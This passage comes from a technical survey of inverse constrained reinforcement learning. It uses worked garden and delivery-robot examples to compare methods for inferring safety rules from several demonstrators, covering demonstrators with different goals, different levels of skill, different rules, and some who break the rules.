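To identify the true cost function exactly, apart from its scale, Kim and colleagues require as many demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, and no demonstrator's behaviour can be a mixture of the others'. Each demonstrator must be optimal and must give up some reward because of the constraint. A 10-by-10 grid with four moves therefore requires 400 demonstrators. The principle is the same as in the roadworks example, where the delivery robot's behaviour under changed options gave a second equation for its unknown costs.

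The second answer requires only good behaviour on average over new tasks drawn from the same source. The number of tasks required then grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with the square of the trajectory length. With 1,000 candidates, trajectories of 100 steps and 95% confidence, the bound still requires about 2,100 tasks to estimate each candidate's average cost to within 10. The maze experiment needed ten, so this theorem doesn't explain why it worked.

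Even with enough goals, the learned constraint can be larger than the rule. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of method recovers all the states from which a violation is inevitable, including those where it has not happened yet. Suppose a delivery robot needs 2 metres to stop from full speed. If it is heading straight at a wall at full speed from 1 metre away, it will hit the wall. No compliant recording contains that situation, whatever the goal, so the learned constraint forbids it as well as the collision. This does no harm for the same robot, which has to avoid that situation anyway to avoid the wall, but the constraint is too strict for a robot whose brakes are good enough to stop in time.

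Their proof requires a demonstrator who visits each safe state at least some of the time. Pooling several tasks makes this more realistic, because the demonstrators only need to cover the safe states together. In their experiment, a simulated vehicle drove between about 200 pairs of start and goal points around a round obstacle. The constraints learned from an agile vehicle and a sluggish one each resembled the set of states from which that vehicle could not avoid a collision. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to states the demonstrations did not cover. More tasks would have helped, but the method must train a new policy for each one.

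### What a violator does to the game

The single-task version tolerates poor demonstrators because it sets the cost limit to the demonstrator's own cost under the learned constraint. It guarantees only that the learned policy earns at least as much as the demonstrator and breaks the true rule at most slightly more. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the demonstrators' actions. The method no longer recovered the rule exactly, but the learned policy earned more than the demonstrator and was just as safe. That is reassuring when the demonstrator is clumsy, but if the demonstrator breaks the rule often, a policy that is just as safe may break it often too.

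With several tasks, the algorithm as written considers only cost functions under which every demonstrator stays within a limit of zero. If costs can't be negative, one person crossing the flower bed rules out every cost function that penalizes crossing it, so the algorithm can't learn the ban for any of the tasks.

The researchers trained their constraint networks in a more forgiving way, with a target output of 1 on the learned policies' steps and −1 on the demonstrators' steps, and outputs limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose ten people find the bed equally tempting, but only one crosses it, on every trip. The demonstrators then cross on 10% of trips and an unconstrained Boltzmann policy on 71%, so the best output for the bed is $(0.71-0.10)/(0.71+0.10)\approx0.75$. This is above the 0.5 threshold the researchers used to draw the maze, so the bed is still marked as forbidden after the first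 round. It would no longer be marked if about 24% of the demonstrators' trips crossed it. As with the classifiers discussed earlier, the output could also fall in later rounds, when the learned policies stop crossing.

### Treating mixtures of demonstrated behaviour as safe

Lindner and colleagues drop the requirement that the observer know anyone's reward. They describe each demonstrator by a list of expected totals, such as average energy per trip, and treat as safe any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals. The survey by Liu and colleagues writes the safe set as

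$$\mathcal{S}=\Big\{\sum_{k}\mu_k\,f(\pi_E^k)\;:\;\mu_k\ge0,\;\sum_k\mu_k=1\Big\},\qquad f(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $f(s,a)$ lists the features of a step and the $\mu_k$ are the mixture weights. $\mathcal{S}$ is the convex hull of the demonstrators' points. With two features, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around those points.

Suppose three delivery robots have different goals. Each unit of energy and each minute on the pavement costs 1, and every robot has a budget of 6 per trip on average. The observer knows the two features but not the costs or the budget.

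| Robot | Average energy | Average minutes on the pavement | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Town centre | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Local | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The safe set is the triangle with corners at (5, 1), (1, 5) and (1, 1). A new robot that averages 2 units and 3 minutes lies inside it, because a mix of 25% express, 50% town centre and 25% local gives the same averages. Its true cost is 5, which is within the budget.

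The safety guarantee holds because a mixture's cost is the same mixture of the demonstrators' costs, provided the cost is a weighted sum of the features. If every demonstrator's cost is at most 6, the mixture's cost is too. This argument doesn't use the rewards, so it applies even to demonstrators who pursue their goals poorly, as long as they comply. It also applies to any number of such constraints at once. But if the true rule also limits something that wasn't measured, such as noise, a policy inside the triangle can break the rule.

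Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set has this guarantee. For any point outside the hull, some straight line separates it from all the demonstrators, and the recordings can't rule out that this line is the true limit.

The safe set is very conservative. If every combination of energy and pavement time were achievable, the budget would allow a triangle with an area of 18, and the safe set has an area of 8, or 44% of it. A robot that averages half a unit of energy and half a minute on the pavement uses less of the budget than any of the demonstrators, but it lies outside the hull. The method has to exclude this robot because it doesn't assume that energy is a cost, and the demonstrations are also consistent with a minimum speed.

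More varied goals make the safe set less conservative. If a fourth robot stays in the depot and uses nothing, the safe set grows to 12, or 67% of what the budget allows. Demonstrators who get the most reward within the budget tend to lie at the corners of the allowed region, so with enough different goals the hull can fill that region.

In tests on grids and in a driving simulation, the method learned safe behaviour that transferred to new tasks, while alternatives based on inverse reinforcement learning often learned unsafe policies. In the driving test, the car could stand still when it found no permitted policy. Standing still usually breaks no rule, so violation counts alone make a method with that fallback look better than it is.

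Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour can't generalise and may do very badly on a new task. The survey repeats this objection and adds that the method rules out any step no demonstrator took. That is true if every state-action pair is its own feature. With coarse features such as energy and pavement time, a robot may use streets that no demonstrator entered, as long as its totals stay within the hull of theirs. Coarser features allow more generalisation but also make it more likely that the true rule depends on something they leave out.

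### One violator enlarges the safe set for everybody

Suppose the observer adds a fifth robot, which ignores the budget and averages 9 units of energy and 1 minute on the pavement, for a cost of 10. If we leave out the robot in the depot, the safe set before this addition is the original triangle, with an area of 8. The fifth robot moves one corner from (5, 1) to (9, 1) and doubles the area to 16, and all of the added area breaks the rule. A new robot rewarded for using energy can now behave like the fifth robot, with a cost of 10 on every trip, and the method will class it as safe.

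More recordings can make the method less conservative, but they can't correct the error a violator introduces, because adding points can only make the hull larger. The hull of 400 compliant robots and one violator still reaches (9, 1).

An occasional slip does less damage because each demonstrator's point is an average over their trips. If the express robot uses 9 units instead of 5 on one trip in ten, its average rises to 5.4, and only 9% of the safe set violates the rule. The observer loses this protection by treating each recording as a separate demonstrator, because the one bad trip then becomes a corner of the safe set.

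Even when the rule is a ban, the hull allows violations at the worst demonstrator's rate. If 99 people never cross the flower bed and one crosses it on 5% of trips, the hull allows everyone to cross it on 5% of trips. A method that matches the pooled average, as Baert and colleagues' method does, would allow crossing on 0.05% of trips.

With many demonstrations, the hull takes a lot of computation, so Lindner and colleagues suggest building it from a subset, adding the demonstrator furthest from the current set each time. A violator far outside the allowed region will be one of the first added. Discarding the outermost demonstrators could remove such violators, but it could also remove demonstrators with unusual goals, whose demonstrations are necessary for the method. Compared with only the local and town-centre robots, the express robot would look like an outlier even though it complies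 perfectly. Lindner and colleagues list the need for safe demonstrations as a limitation.

### Learning each person's preferences along with the rule

Shah and colleagues also leave the rewards unknown, but they estimate them. Their method, Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), assumes that there are $K$ types of demonstrator who share a set $C$ of forbidden states and differ in how much they like each feature. Nobody labels the recordings by type. If type $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the demonstrators and has preferences $w_k$, the probability of a trajectory is

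$$P(\xi)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\frac{e^{w_k\cdot\phi(\xi)}}{Z(C,w_k)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi).$$

Each term is the Boltzmann model from the garden example with its own reward. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. For each recording, compute the probability that it came from each type. If a path is four times as probable under a liking for grass as under a liking for rocks, and the types are equally common, it belongs to the grass type with probability 80%.
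2. Update each type's share of the recordings.
3. Adjust each type's preferences to fit the recordings, weighted by those probabilities.
4. Among the states that nobody visited, ban the one whose ban most increases the probability of all the recordings. Continue until the improvement falls below a threshold.

Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on small grids with grass, rocks and forbidden water. They mixed ten trajectories from a simulated demonstrator who prefers grass with ten from one who prefers rocks. MOCI inferred that water was forbidden and identified each demonstrator's main preference, but it also marked as forbidden some ordinary cells that neither demonstrator had visited.

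On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI's constraint error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood search that follows McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for ICRL. If each cell is either forbidden or not, this would mean less than one wrong cell out of 25 for MOCI, about six for the search and about nine for ICRL. MOCI took 2.4 times as long as the search but was 13 times faster than ICRL.

Another test casts doubt on the explanation for this advantage. The researchers reran MOCI on the same kind of mixed data, but let it assume only one type of demonstrator. The table gives averages over 50 sets of demonstrations.

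| | One type assumed | Two types assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint error | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| Forbidden cells found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Inferred bans that were correct | 85.7% | 86.9% |

Separating the two goals improved the constraint only slightly, and the difference in error is far smaller than the variation between datasets. A set of 20 recordings was about twice as probable with two types as with one, which is a small gain. The version with one type still had about a tenth of the baselines' error, so most of the improvement over them must come from something other than separating the goals. It may come from MOCI fitting the reward to the data, while the baselines take it as given.

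Pooling demonstrations may matter more than separating them by type, because MOCI rules out every visited cell as a candidate constraint, whoever visited it. This also makes MOCI vulnerable to violators. If one rock-lover wades through the water once, MOCI can never ban that cell for anyone. Adding a third type for people who like water would not restore the ban, because the formula gives any trajectory through a forbidden cell zero probability under every type.

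Learning the rewards also makes it harder to tell a rule from a preference, and varied goals don't help if everyone shares the preference. MOCI inferred a constraint against water, and the rewards it learned for both types also penalized water. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the rewards are known.

### What it means to share a budget

A budget that covers several tasks can apply to each person separately or to the group's average. This question doesn't arise for MOCI, which infers only bans, and its researchers list the lack of soft constraints as a limitation. Lindner and colleagues assume that every demonstrator keeps to the same unknown budget. If the budgets actually differ, their method assigns everyone the loosest one.

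Kim and colleagues assume that the demonstrators' average cost over tasks is at most zero. Their theory allows negative costs, so this limit can describe a budget. For example, with a budget of 3 units of energy per trip, the cost is the energy used minus 3. The constraint networks in their experiments had outputs between 0 and 1, and if those outputs are the costs, a limit of zero bans anything with a positive cost.

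A limit on the average lets individual tasks exceed it. Suppose the hospital robot uses 4 units of energy per trip and the parcel robot uses 2. Their average of 3 satisfies the assumption. But the algorithm keeps only constraints that every demonstrator satisfies, so it discards the true limit of 3 and cannot learn an energy limit below 4. The convex hull also extends to 4. If the limit of 3 applied to the average of the whole fleet, a new fleet in which every robot used 4 would exceed it by a third.

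The guarantee for new tasks is also an average. A learned policy can far exceed the demonstrator's cost at the hospital if it stays well below that cost on parcel rounds, so anyone who needs the limit to hold on every task has to check each task separately.

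## What if the demonstrators differ in skill or follow different rules?

Suppose a line runs down the middle of a park, and two groups of people walk from the gate to the pond. One group must keep left of the line and the other must keep right. Both routes take the same time, and nobody recorded who belongs to which group.

If equal numbers of walkers must keep left and must keep right, half of the recordings show each side. People with no rule would produce the same mixture, so a method that pools the recordings infers no rule. If 70% of the walkers must keep left and the rest must keep right, the method infers a wrong rule. The smoothed likelihood behind ICRL gives the left side a score of 1 and the right side a score of 0.43, which is a penalty of 0.85 points for going right. A Boltzmann robot with this rule breaks the majority's rule on 30% of trips and the minority's on 70%. A robot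 that maximises reward always keeps left, so it breaks the minority's rule on every trip.

### Sorting the recordings by type

*Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of trucks and cars, which need to keep different distances from the vehicle in front. Its method, MMICRL, learns a separate constraint and policy for each type of demonstrator, without labels showing which demonstrator belongs to which type.

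The first step sorts the recordings. MMICRL samples trajectories from each type's policy and uses them to train a density model $p(s,a\mid z)$ for each type $z$. It then assigns each demonstration $\tau$ to the type that makes its steps most probable:

$$z(\tau)=\arg\max_z\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\log p(s,a\mid z),\qquad p(z\mid\tau)=\frac{\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau}p(s,a\mid z)}{\sum_{z'}\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau}p(s,a\mid z')} .$$

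The second formula gives the probability of each type if all types are equally common. Whole trajectories identify the type better than single steps because different types often behave alike for a while. If a step is twice as probable under one type as under another, the first type has a probability of only 67% after that step, but 99.9% after ten such steps. The formula treats the steps as independent, so it overstates the certainty when consecutive steps are nearly the same.

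The second step updates each type's constraint as ICRL does, but compares only the recordings assigned to that type with trajectories from that type's policy.

The third step improves each type's policy within its constraint. Writing $H$ for the entropy of a policy's trajectories, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi(\cdot\mid z)}\big[r(\tau)+\alpha_1\log p(z\mid\tau)\big]+(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)\,H\big[\pi(\cdot\mid z)\big].$$

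The term $\log p(z\mid\tau)$ rewards a policy for producing trajectories from which its type can be identified. The weight $\alpha_1$ encourages variety across types, and $\alpha_2$ discourages variety within a type.

Early in training the density model is poor, and the logarithm can produce penalties large enough to drown out the task reward. Qiao and colleagues therefore replace it with a comparison of features. From each trajectory of a type, they select the step that is most typical of that type relative to the others. If $V_z$ is the set of selected steps and $x_t$ is the policy's step at time $t$, the replacement is

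$$\sum_t\log\frac{\exp\sum_{v\in V_z}\cos(x_t,v)}{\sum_{z'}\exp\sum_{v\in V_{z'}}\cos(x_t,v)} ,$$

where $\cos$ measures how similar the features of two steps are.

To justify the sorting, Qiao and colleagues cite a theorem that no two policies visit states and actions in the same proportions. Different policies can therefore be told apart in principle, but the theorem doesn't show why they differ. MMICRL assumes that everyone has the same known reward, so it attributes every difference to a rule. Shah and colleagues instead assume that everyone shares one rule and has different goals. If half of the walkers in the park keep right because they like the shade, MMICRL will infer that the left side is forbidden to them, while Shah and colleagues' method will infer that they like shade.

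### Violation rates for each type

The MMICRL experiments used four 7-by-7 grids, three with two types of demonstrator and one with three. Every demonstration followed its own type's rule. On the grid with three types, the policy trained with ICRL's single constraint broke the three types' rules in 100%, 0% and 100% of runs respectively, so it had learned only one type's rule. MMICRL had no violations on that grid, and its violation rates on the other grids were between 0% and 10%.

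A rival method that sorted single steps also had no violations on the first grid, but its agents reached the goal in only 33% of runs for one type and never for the other.

The next tests used two types of simulated robot, one moving forwards and the other backwards, with opposite position limits. Each table cell gives the result for the first type, then the second. ICRL here is the single-constraint version, and the reward counts only what the robot earned before its first violation.

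| Robot | Position limits | Violation rate: ICRL | Violation rate: MMICRL | Reward: ICRL | Reward: MMICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −3 / 3 | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0% | 49 / 3,450 | 6,120 / 3,060 |
| Ant | −3 / 3 | 0% / 67% | 0% / 0% | 18,000 / 3,310 | 21,300 / 21,700 |
| Swimmer | −0.01 / 0.01 | 79% / 100% | 55% / 28% | 201 / 0.8 | 407 / 648 |
| Walker | −0.1 / 0.1 | 100% / 100% | 31% / 25% | 26 / 73 | 898 / 1,530 |

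The single constraint failed for at least one type of demonstrator on every robot. MMICRL did much better, but on the swimmer and the walker it still broke the rule in a quarter to a half of runs. The limits on these robots are very close to zero, so a small wobble may be enough to cross them. The averages come from only three training runs, and many of the violation rates have standard deviations of about 20 percentage points.

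These robots are also easy to sort, because almost every step shows which way the robot is heading. Demonstrators whose rules differ only in strictness are harder to sort. In a test on German motorway data, one type of car had to keep at least 20 metres from the car in front and the other at least 40. A driver who keeps 50 metres away complies with both rules, so that recording doesn't reveal the driver's type. The learned policies for the first type stayed above 20 metres, and those for the second mostly stayed above 40. Qiao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

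One experiment tested whether MMICRL could recover from bad sorting by giving 20% of the trajectories random wrong labels in the first round. The final results hardly changed. MMICRL sorts the trajectories again in every round, so this shows that it can recover from a bad start, but not that it can sort trajectories that are ambiguous in every round.

### Choosing the number of types

The user has to choose the number of types in advance. In small tests on grids, the researchers set it too high, too low and correctly:

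| True number of types | Number the user set | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 4 | 0% |

When the number was too low, one type ended up with the wrong constraint in every run, so the researchers treat the number as an upper bound.

A generous upper bound on the number of types can do harm even when the violation rate is 0%, because constraints that are too strict also prevent violations. Extra types leave fewer recordings for each one. Suppose 30 recordings come from robots that all obey the ban on the flower bed, and each robot takes the legitimate long detour 12% of the time. The chance that the detour is missing from all 30 recordings is 2%. If the method splits them at random into three groups of ten, the chance that at least one group has no detour is 62%, and the search might then ban the detour for that group.

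Sorting by similarity could make this worse. A density model might put everyone who went round the bed in one type and everyone who took the detour in another, and the constraints inferred for each type could then ban the other type's route.

### Ranking demonstrations from good to bad

Demonstrators who follow the same rule can still differ in skill. Someone who knows the demonstrators can supply this information by ranking the recordings. Papadimitriou and Brown ask a user to sort demonstrations into groups from best to worst, and then infer which penalties would justify the ranking. If $\tau_i$ comes from a better group $k$ and $\tau_j$ from a worse group $\ell$, the probability that the user prefers $\tau_i$ is

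$$P(\tau_i\succ\tau_j)=\frac{e^{\,b\bar R(\tau_i)-m_{k\ell}}}{e^{\,b\bar R(\tau_i)-m_{k\ell}}+e^{\,b\bar R(\tau_j)}} .$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average reward per step after subtracting penalties, $b$ sets how closely the ranking follows the reward, and $m_{k\ell}$ is the margin between the two groups. The likelihood of a set of penalties is the product of these probabilities over all pairs of demonstrations from different groups. With three groups of 60 demonstrations each, there are 10,800 pairs.

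The margin lets the user express how much worse one group is than another. With $b=1$ and no margin, a reward difference of 1 point gives a preference probability of 73%. With a margin of 3, the same difference gives 12%, and it takes a difference of 4 points to get back to 73%. A large margin therefore pushes the inferred penalties up.

Ranking can make a poor but lawful demonstration useful. In the garden example, if the user prefers going round the bed to crossing it, the penalty for crossing should be more than 1 point. If the user also prefers the long detour to crossing, the penalty should be more than 3 points.

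In Papadimitriou and Brown's task with penalties of 10 and 100, a simulated point had to reach a goal while avoiding two regions. Without margins, the method correctly identified both constraints. They then specified that the gap between the bad and very bad groups was about four times the gap between the good and bad groups. The method tried several sets of margins and kept the one that best reproduced this ratio, which improved the inferred penalties considerably. The ratio came from the demonstrations' true rewards, but a real user would have to estimate it.

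In another test, the HalfCheetah robot received a penalty beyond position 8, and the Ant robot beyond position 10. Papadimitriou and Brown compared their method with the one by Gaurav and colleagues, which learns a cost function under a budget. The errors in the table are the square roots of the reported mean squared errors.

| Robot | Position error: ranking | Position error: Gaurav and colleagues | Running time: ranking | Running time: Gaurav and colleagues |
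|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.3 | 8.4 | 55 minutes | 5.7 hours |
| Ant | 0.4 | 10.2 | 53 minutes | 6.3 hours |

The rival method tended to place the limit near the robots' starting point, which is far too strict. But the comparison favours the ranking method, because it received 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, sorted into groups, while the rival method received 200 good ones, some of which broke the rule. The true rule was also a penalty, the kind of rule the ranking method assumes.

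Papadimitriou and Brown also assume the task reward is known. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) removes this assumption and treats a crowd's preferences as a mixture of unknown objectives.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Without a ranking, an observer can try to estimate skill from the recordings. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this to infer a reward, not a constraint. Their method, IRLEED, assumes that all demonstrators have the same goal but make two kinds of mistake. They may misjudge what is valuable, and they may choose carelessly. When actions have predictable outcomes, the probability that demonstrator $i$ produces a trajectory is

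$$P_i(\tau)\propto\exp\!\big(b_i\,(\theta+\delta_i)\cdot f(\tau)\big).$$

The vector $f(\tau)$ counts the features of the trajectory, and $\theta$ gives each feature's true value. The vector $\delta_i$ is demonstrator $i$'s misjudgement of these values. The precision $b_i$ is close to zero for someone who chooses almost at random and large for someone who nearly always picks the best option.

The algorithm adjusts $\theta$ in the direction

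$$\sum_i b_i\big(f_i^{\text{demo}}-f_i^{\text{model}}\big),$$

where the bracket is the difference between demonstrator $i$'s average feature counts and the model's prediction. Precise demonstrators therefore have more influence on the shared goal. The algorithm adjusts $\delta_i$ using only demonstrator $i$'s recordings. It raises $b_i$ if the demonstrator earned more than the model predicted, and lowers it if the demonstrator earned less.

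Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on pooled recordings can only match the average demonstrator. Their method, IRLEED, did 30.3% better on average in grid tests with five simulated demonstrators each. In the game Space Invaders, using recordings from a trained program and from human players, IRLEED scored 910 points against 755 for a method that ignored differences in skill. IRLEED also did better than that method with a simulated hopping robot, but learning from a mixture of good and bad demonstrations was still worse than learning only from the good ones.

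IRLEED needs each recording labelled with the person who made it. Even with these labels, the values of $\theta$ and $\delta_i$ aren't unique, because adding 1 to every value in $\theta$ and subtracting 1 from every $\delta_i$ leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani handle this by penalising large values of $\delta_i$. As a result, a mistake that all the demonstrators share ends up in $\theta$, where it looks like part of the goal.

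To adapt IRLEED to constraints, one could keep the known reward $R$ and estimate a shared penalty $w$ on the features $\phi$:

$$P_i(\tau)\propto\exp\!\big(b_i\,[R(\tau)-(w+\delta_i)\cdot\phi(\tau)]\big).$$

Knowing the reward helps, because we can estimate $b_i$ from how sharply a person responds to differences in reward. But $\delta_i$ could now mean either that the person misjudges the rule or that a different rule applies to them. If half of the demonstrators have a penalty of 0 and half have a penalty of 4, the shared estimate will be about 2, which fits neither group. The adaptation would therefore also need separate types, as in MMICRL. The adaptation could learn a finite penalty but not a strict ban. If everyone broke the rule to the same extent, $w$ would be too low for everyone.

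### Declaring how far each demonstrator falls short

Skill estimates depend on a model of how people make mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid such a model by asking for one number per demonstrator, an upper limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how much reward that demonstrator falls short of the best possible. They then keep every reward function that is consistent with all the limits:

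$$\mathcal{R}=\Big\{r:\;\max_\pi J(\pi,r)-J(\pi_k,r)\le\varepsilon_k\ \text{ for every demonstrator } k\Big\}.$$

Each demonstrator rules out some reward functions, so adding demonstrators can only shrink the set. A new demonstrator is certain to shrink it if

$$\varepsilon'<\frac{\text{share of time the new demonstrator spends on unseen steps}}{\text{number of different steps seen so far}} .$$

If the earlier demonstrators covered 100 steps and the new one spends 20% of the time on unseen steps, the limit has to be below 0.002, on a scale where the rewards of all possible steps add up to 1. Less accurate demonstrators can also shrink the set, but this condition doesn't guarantee that they will.

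The set can be accurate even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as their strengths together cover the whole task. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the truly optimal behaviour scored below the maximum possible under the inferred reward. This shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. For a maximum-entropy method that pooled the demonstrations, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

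They also fine-tuned a small language model on arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools correctly. The learned model preferred the best answer to one with a small error 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method.

A reward function that gives every step the same value satisfies every limit, so the researchers must still choose from the set. They pick the reward function that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a weak baseline policy. They acknowledge that the limits may not be known in practice. If a limit is too small, the set may exclude the true reward, and if all the limits are too large, the set rules out few reward functions.

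For constraint inference the reward is known, so the unknown is the cost function $c$. The corresponding conditions would be that every demonstrator stays within the budget, and that no policy within the budget earns too much more than any of them:

$$J(\pi_k,c)\le\beta\ \text{ for every } k,\qquad J(\pi,c)>\beta\ \text{ whenever }\ J(\pi,r)>\min_k\big[J(\pi_k,r)+\varepsilon_k\big].$$

In the garden, suppose a novice with a declared limit of 2 takes the long detour and earns 0 points, and a skilled walker with a limit of 0 goes round the bed and earns 2. Each implies that nobody can lawfully earn more than 2 points. Crossing the bed earns 3, so it must be forbidden, and both recorded routes must be allowed. If the user wrongly declared the novice perfect, with a limit of 0, the path round the bed would also have to be forbidden. But the skilled walker took that path, so no cost function would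 fit, and the user would know that something was wrong.

The same check fails for a demonstrator who sometimes breaks the rule, because the first condition assumes that every recording follows it. The user would also have to declare how far each demonstrator may exceed the budget. Even if those declarations were correct, the rule "do not earn more than 2 points" would also fit, as it does in the feasible cost set.

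### Can unlabelled recordings separate skill from strictness?

Suppose nobody has ranked the recordings or declared any limits. A clumsy person who follows a strict rule and a skilled person who follows a lax one may break their rules equally often. The table describes three demonstrators in the garden by the precision $b$ from IRLEED and a penalty for each route they might avoid.

| Demonstrator | Precision $b$ | Penalty for crossing | Penalty for going round | Across | Round | Detour |
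|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy, strict rule | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 6% | 69% | 25% |
| Skilled, lax rule | 2 | 2.4 | 0 | 6% | 93% | 2% |
| Skilled, two rules | 2 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 6% | 69% | 25% |

The clumsy and the lax demonstrators both cross the bed on 6% of trips, but the clumsy one takes the detour around it far more often. Neither has a rule against the detour, so how often they take it measures their skill. The difference between them matters if crossing earns 5 points instead of 3, because the clumsy demonstrator then crosses on 14% of trips and the lax one on 77%.

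This works only because the garden has two lawful routes with different rewards. With one lawful route, the recordings would give a single ratio, which is not enough to work out both the precision and the penalty.

In the last row, a skilled person with an additional mild rule against the path round the bed takes every route exactly as often as the clumsy person with one strict rule, so their routes can't tell us which is which. Changing the rewards could separate them. If the path earned 3 points instead of 2, the clumsy person would take it on 79% of trips and the skilled person on 94%.

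The calculation assumes that both people are Boltzmann demonstrators. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone can't uniquely separate what an agent wants from how it plans, even if an observer watches it in many environments. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Their result also applies to penalties, which are negative rewards. An observer has to add assumptions, such as a known reward or a particular model of mistakes.

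*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every demonstrator's steps are a mixture of optimal and suboptimal behaviour in unknown proportions. The steps have no quality labels, but the observer knows which demonstrator produced each one. The method trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator from the step, and uses the differences between demonstrators to estimate how likely each step is to be optimal.

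Fitting the mixture doesn't show which of its two parts is the good one, so the method may label optimal steps as suboptimal. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check a few steps, and report that a single check works about as well as five. In constraint inference, the same mistake would produce constraints that ban lawful behaviour and permit violations.

The method also needs the demonstrators to differ a lot. In tests with six simulated demonstrators whose share of optimal steps ranged from 10% to 90%, it classified at least 99.9% of steps correctly. When the shares ranged from 5% to 15%, only 43% to 79% of the steps it marked as optimal were optimal. Letting the agent practise and refining the scores raised that share to between 88% and 99.9%.

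Pan and colleagues' method gives each step a single score for quality, so it can't distinguish a slow, lawful step from a fast, unlawful one. An observer who wants to know the rule needs information about violations specifically. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, use a small set of recordings that a user has labelled as bad, such as drivers running red lights, and a large unlabelled set with varying numbers of violations. They learn a cost $\tilde c$ between 0 and 1 for each step, so that a bad trajectory $\tau_N$ usually has a higher total cost than an unlabelled one $\tau_U$:

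$$P(\tau_N\text{ is worse})=\frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)}+e^{C(\tau_U)}},\qquad C(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde c(s_t,a_t).$$

Some unlabelled trajectories are as bad as the labelled ones, but on average they are better. The same researchers' earlier method, *SafeMIL* (2025), also uses whole trajectories labelled as bad to learn which steps are risky.

OSIL then trains a policy to imitate the unlabelled recordings while keeping the learned cost low. In tests on six simulated tasks, its policies were about as safe as those of a method that knew the true rewards and costs. On one navigation task, its performance declined gradually as the number of labelled trajectories fell from 50 to 5. The final training formula weights the cost but has no budget, so the method doesn't recover how much violation the rule allows.

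OSIL avoids confusing skill with strictness by assuming that all the recordings, labelled and unlabelled, earn a high reward. If novices had produced some of the unlabelled recordings, the policy would learn to copy their mistakes along with the skilled drivers' habits. Burnwal and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it needs many high-reward recordings.

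## When are clumsiness and caution mistaken for a rule?

Someone walks from a gate to a shed along a 12-metre path. Two other paths, 10 and 11 metres long, also lead there, but no recording shows anyone using them. If the walker always takes the shortest permitted path, each of the shorter ones must contain a forbidden spot. If the walker may take a path up to 20% longer than the shortest permitted one, neither needs to contain any, because 12 metres is exactly 20% more than 10.

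Constraint inference treats every reward that the demonstrator passed up as evidence of a prohibition. But people also pass up rewards out of habit or caution, or because they can't steer well with a joystick. The recordings look the same as if a rule had stopped them, so a robot that learns from these recordings becomes too strict.

### How much worse than the best?

Chou and colleagues make the allowance for imperfect demonstrators explicit. Let $\ell(\xi)$ be the quantity that the demonstrator tries to keep small, such as the length of path $\xi$. If $\xi^*$ is the best permitted path and $\hat\xi$ the recorded one, they assume that

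$$\ell(\xi^*)\le \ell(\hat\xi)\le(1+\delta)\,\ell(\xi^*),$$

where $\delta$ is the largest shortfall the observer is willing to allow. The best permitted path is then at least $\ell(\hat\xi)/(1+\delta)$ long, so only paths shorter than that must break an unknown rule.

Suppose the 10-metre path does cross a forbidden flower bed, and the 11-metre path is open but the walker takes the 12-metre one out of habit. The true shortfall is then 9%.

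| Assumed $\delta$ | Paths shorter than this must break a rule | 10-metre path | 11-metre path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0 m | Forbidden | Forbidden (false) |
| 5% | 11.4 m | Forbidden | Forbidden (false) |
| 10% | 10.9 m | Forbidden | No conclusion |
| 20% | 10.0 m | No conclusion (real ban missed) | No conclusion |

The method infers false rules if the bound is too small and misses real ones if it is too large. Chou and colleagues warn that it may learn little if $\delta$ is large. Recordings can show that the bound is too small, but not that it is large enough. For example, if the same walker once took an 11-metre path, the 12-metre trips were at least 9% longer than necessary, and more if an even shorter path was open.

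A generous allowance also makes it harder for the method to locate a forbidden spot. A forbidden spot could lie anywhere along a shorter path, so Chou and colleagues change one short stretch of the recorded path and keep the rest, which means any violation must lie in the changed stretch. Suppose such a change shortens the path from 12 metres to 11.5. If the demonstrator is optimal, the new stretch must contain a forbidden spot. With an allowance of 20%, this no longer follows, because the shortest permitted path could be as short as 10 metres. The 20% can't be applied to each stretch separately, because the walker may have wasted both extra metres in one place, walking 3 metres where 1 would do.

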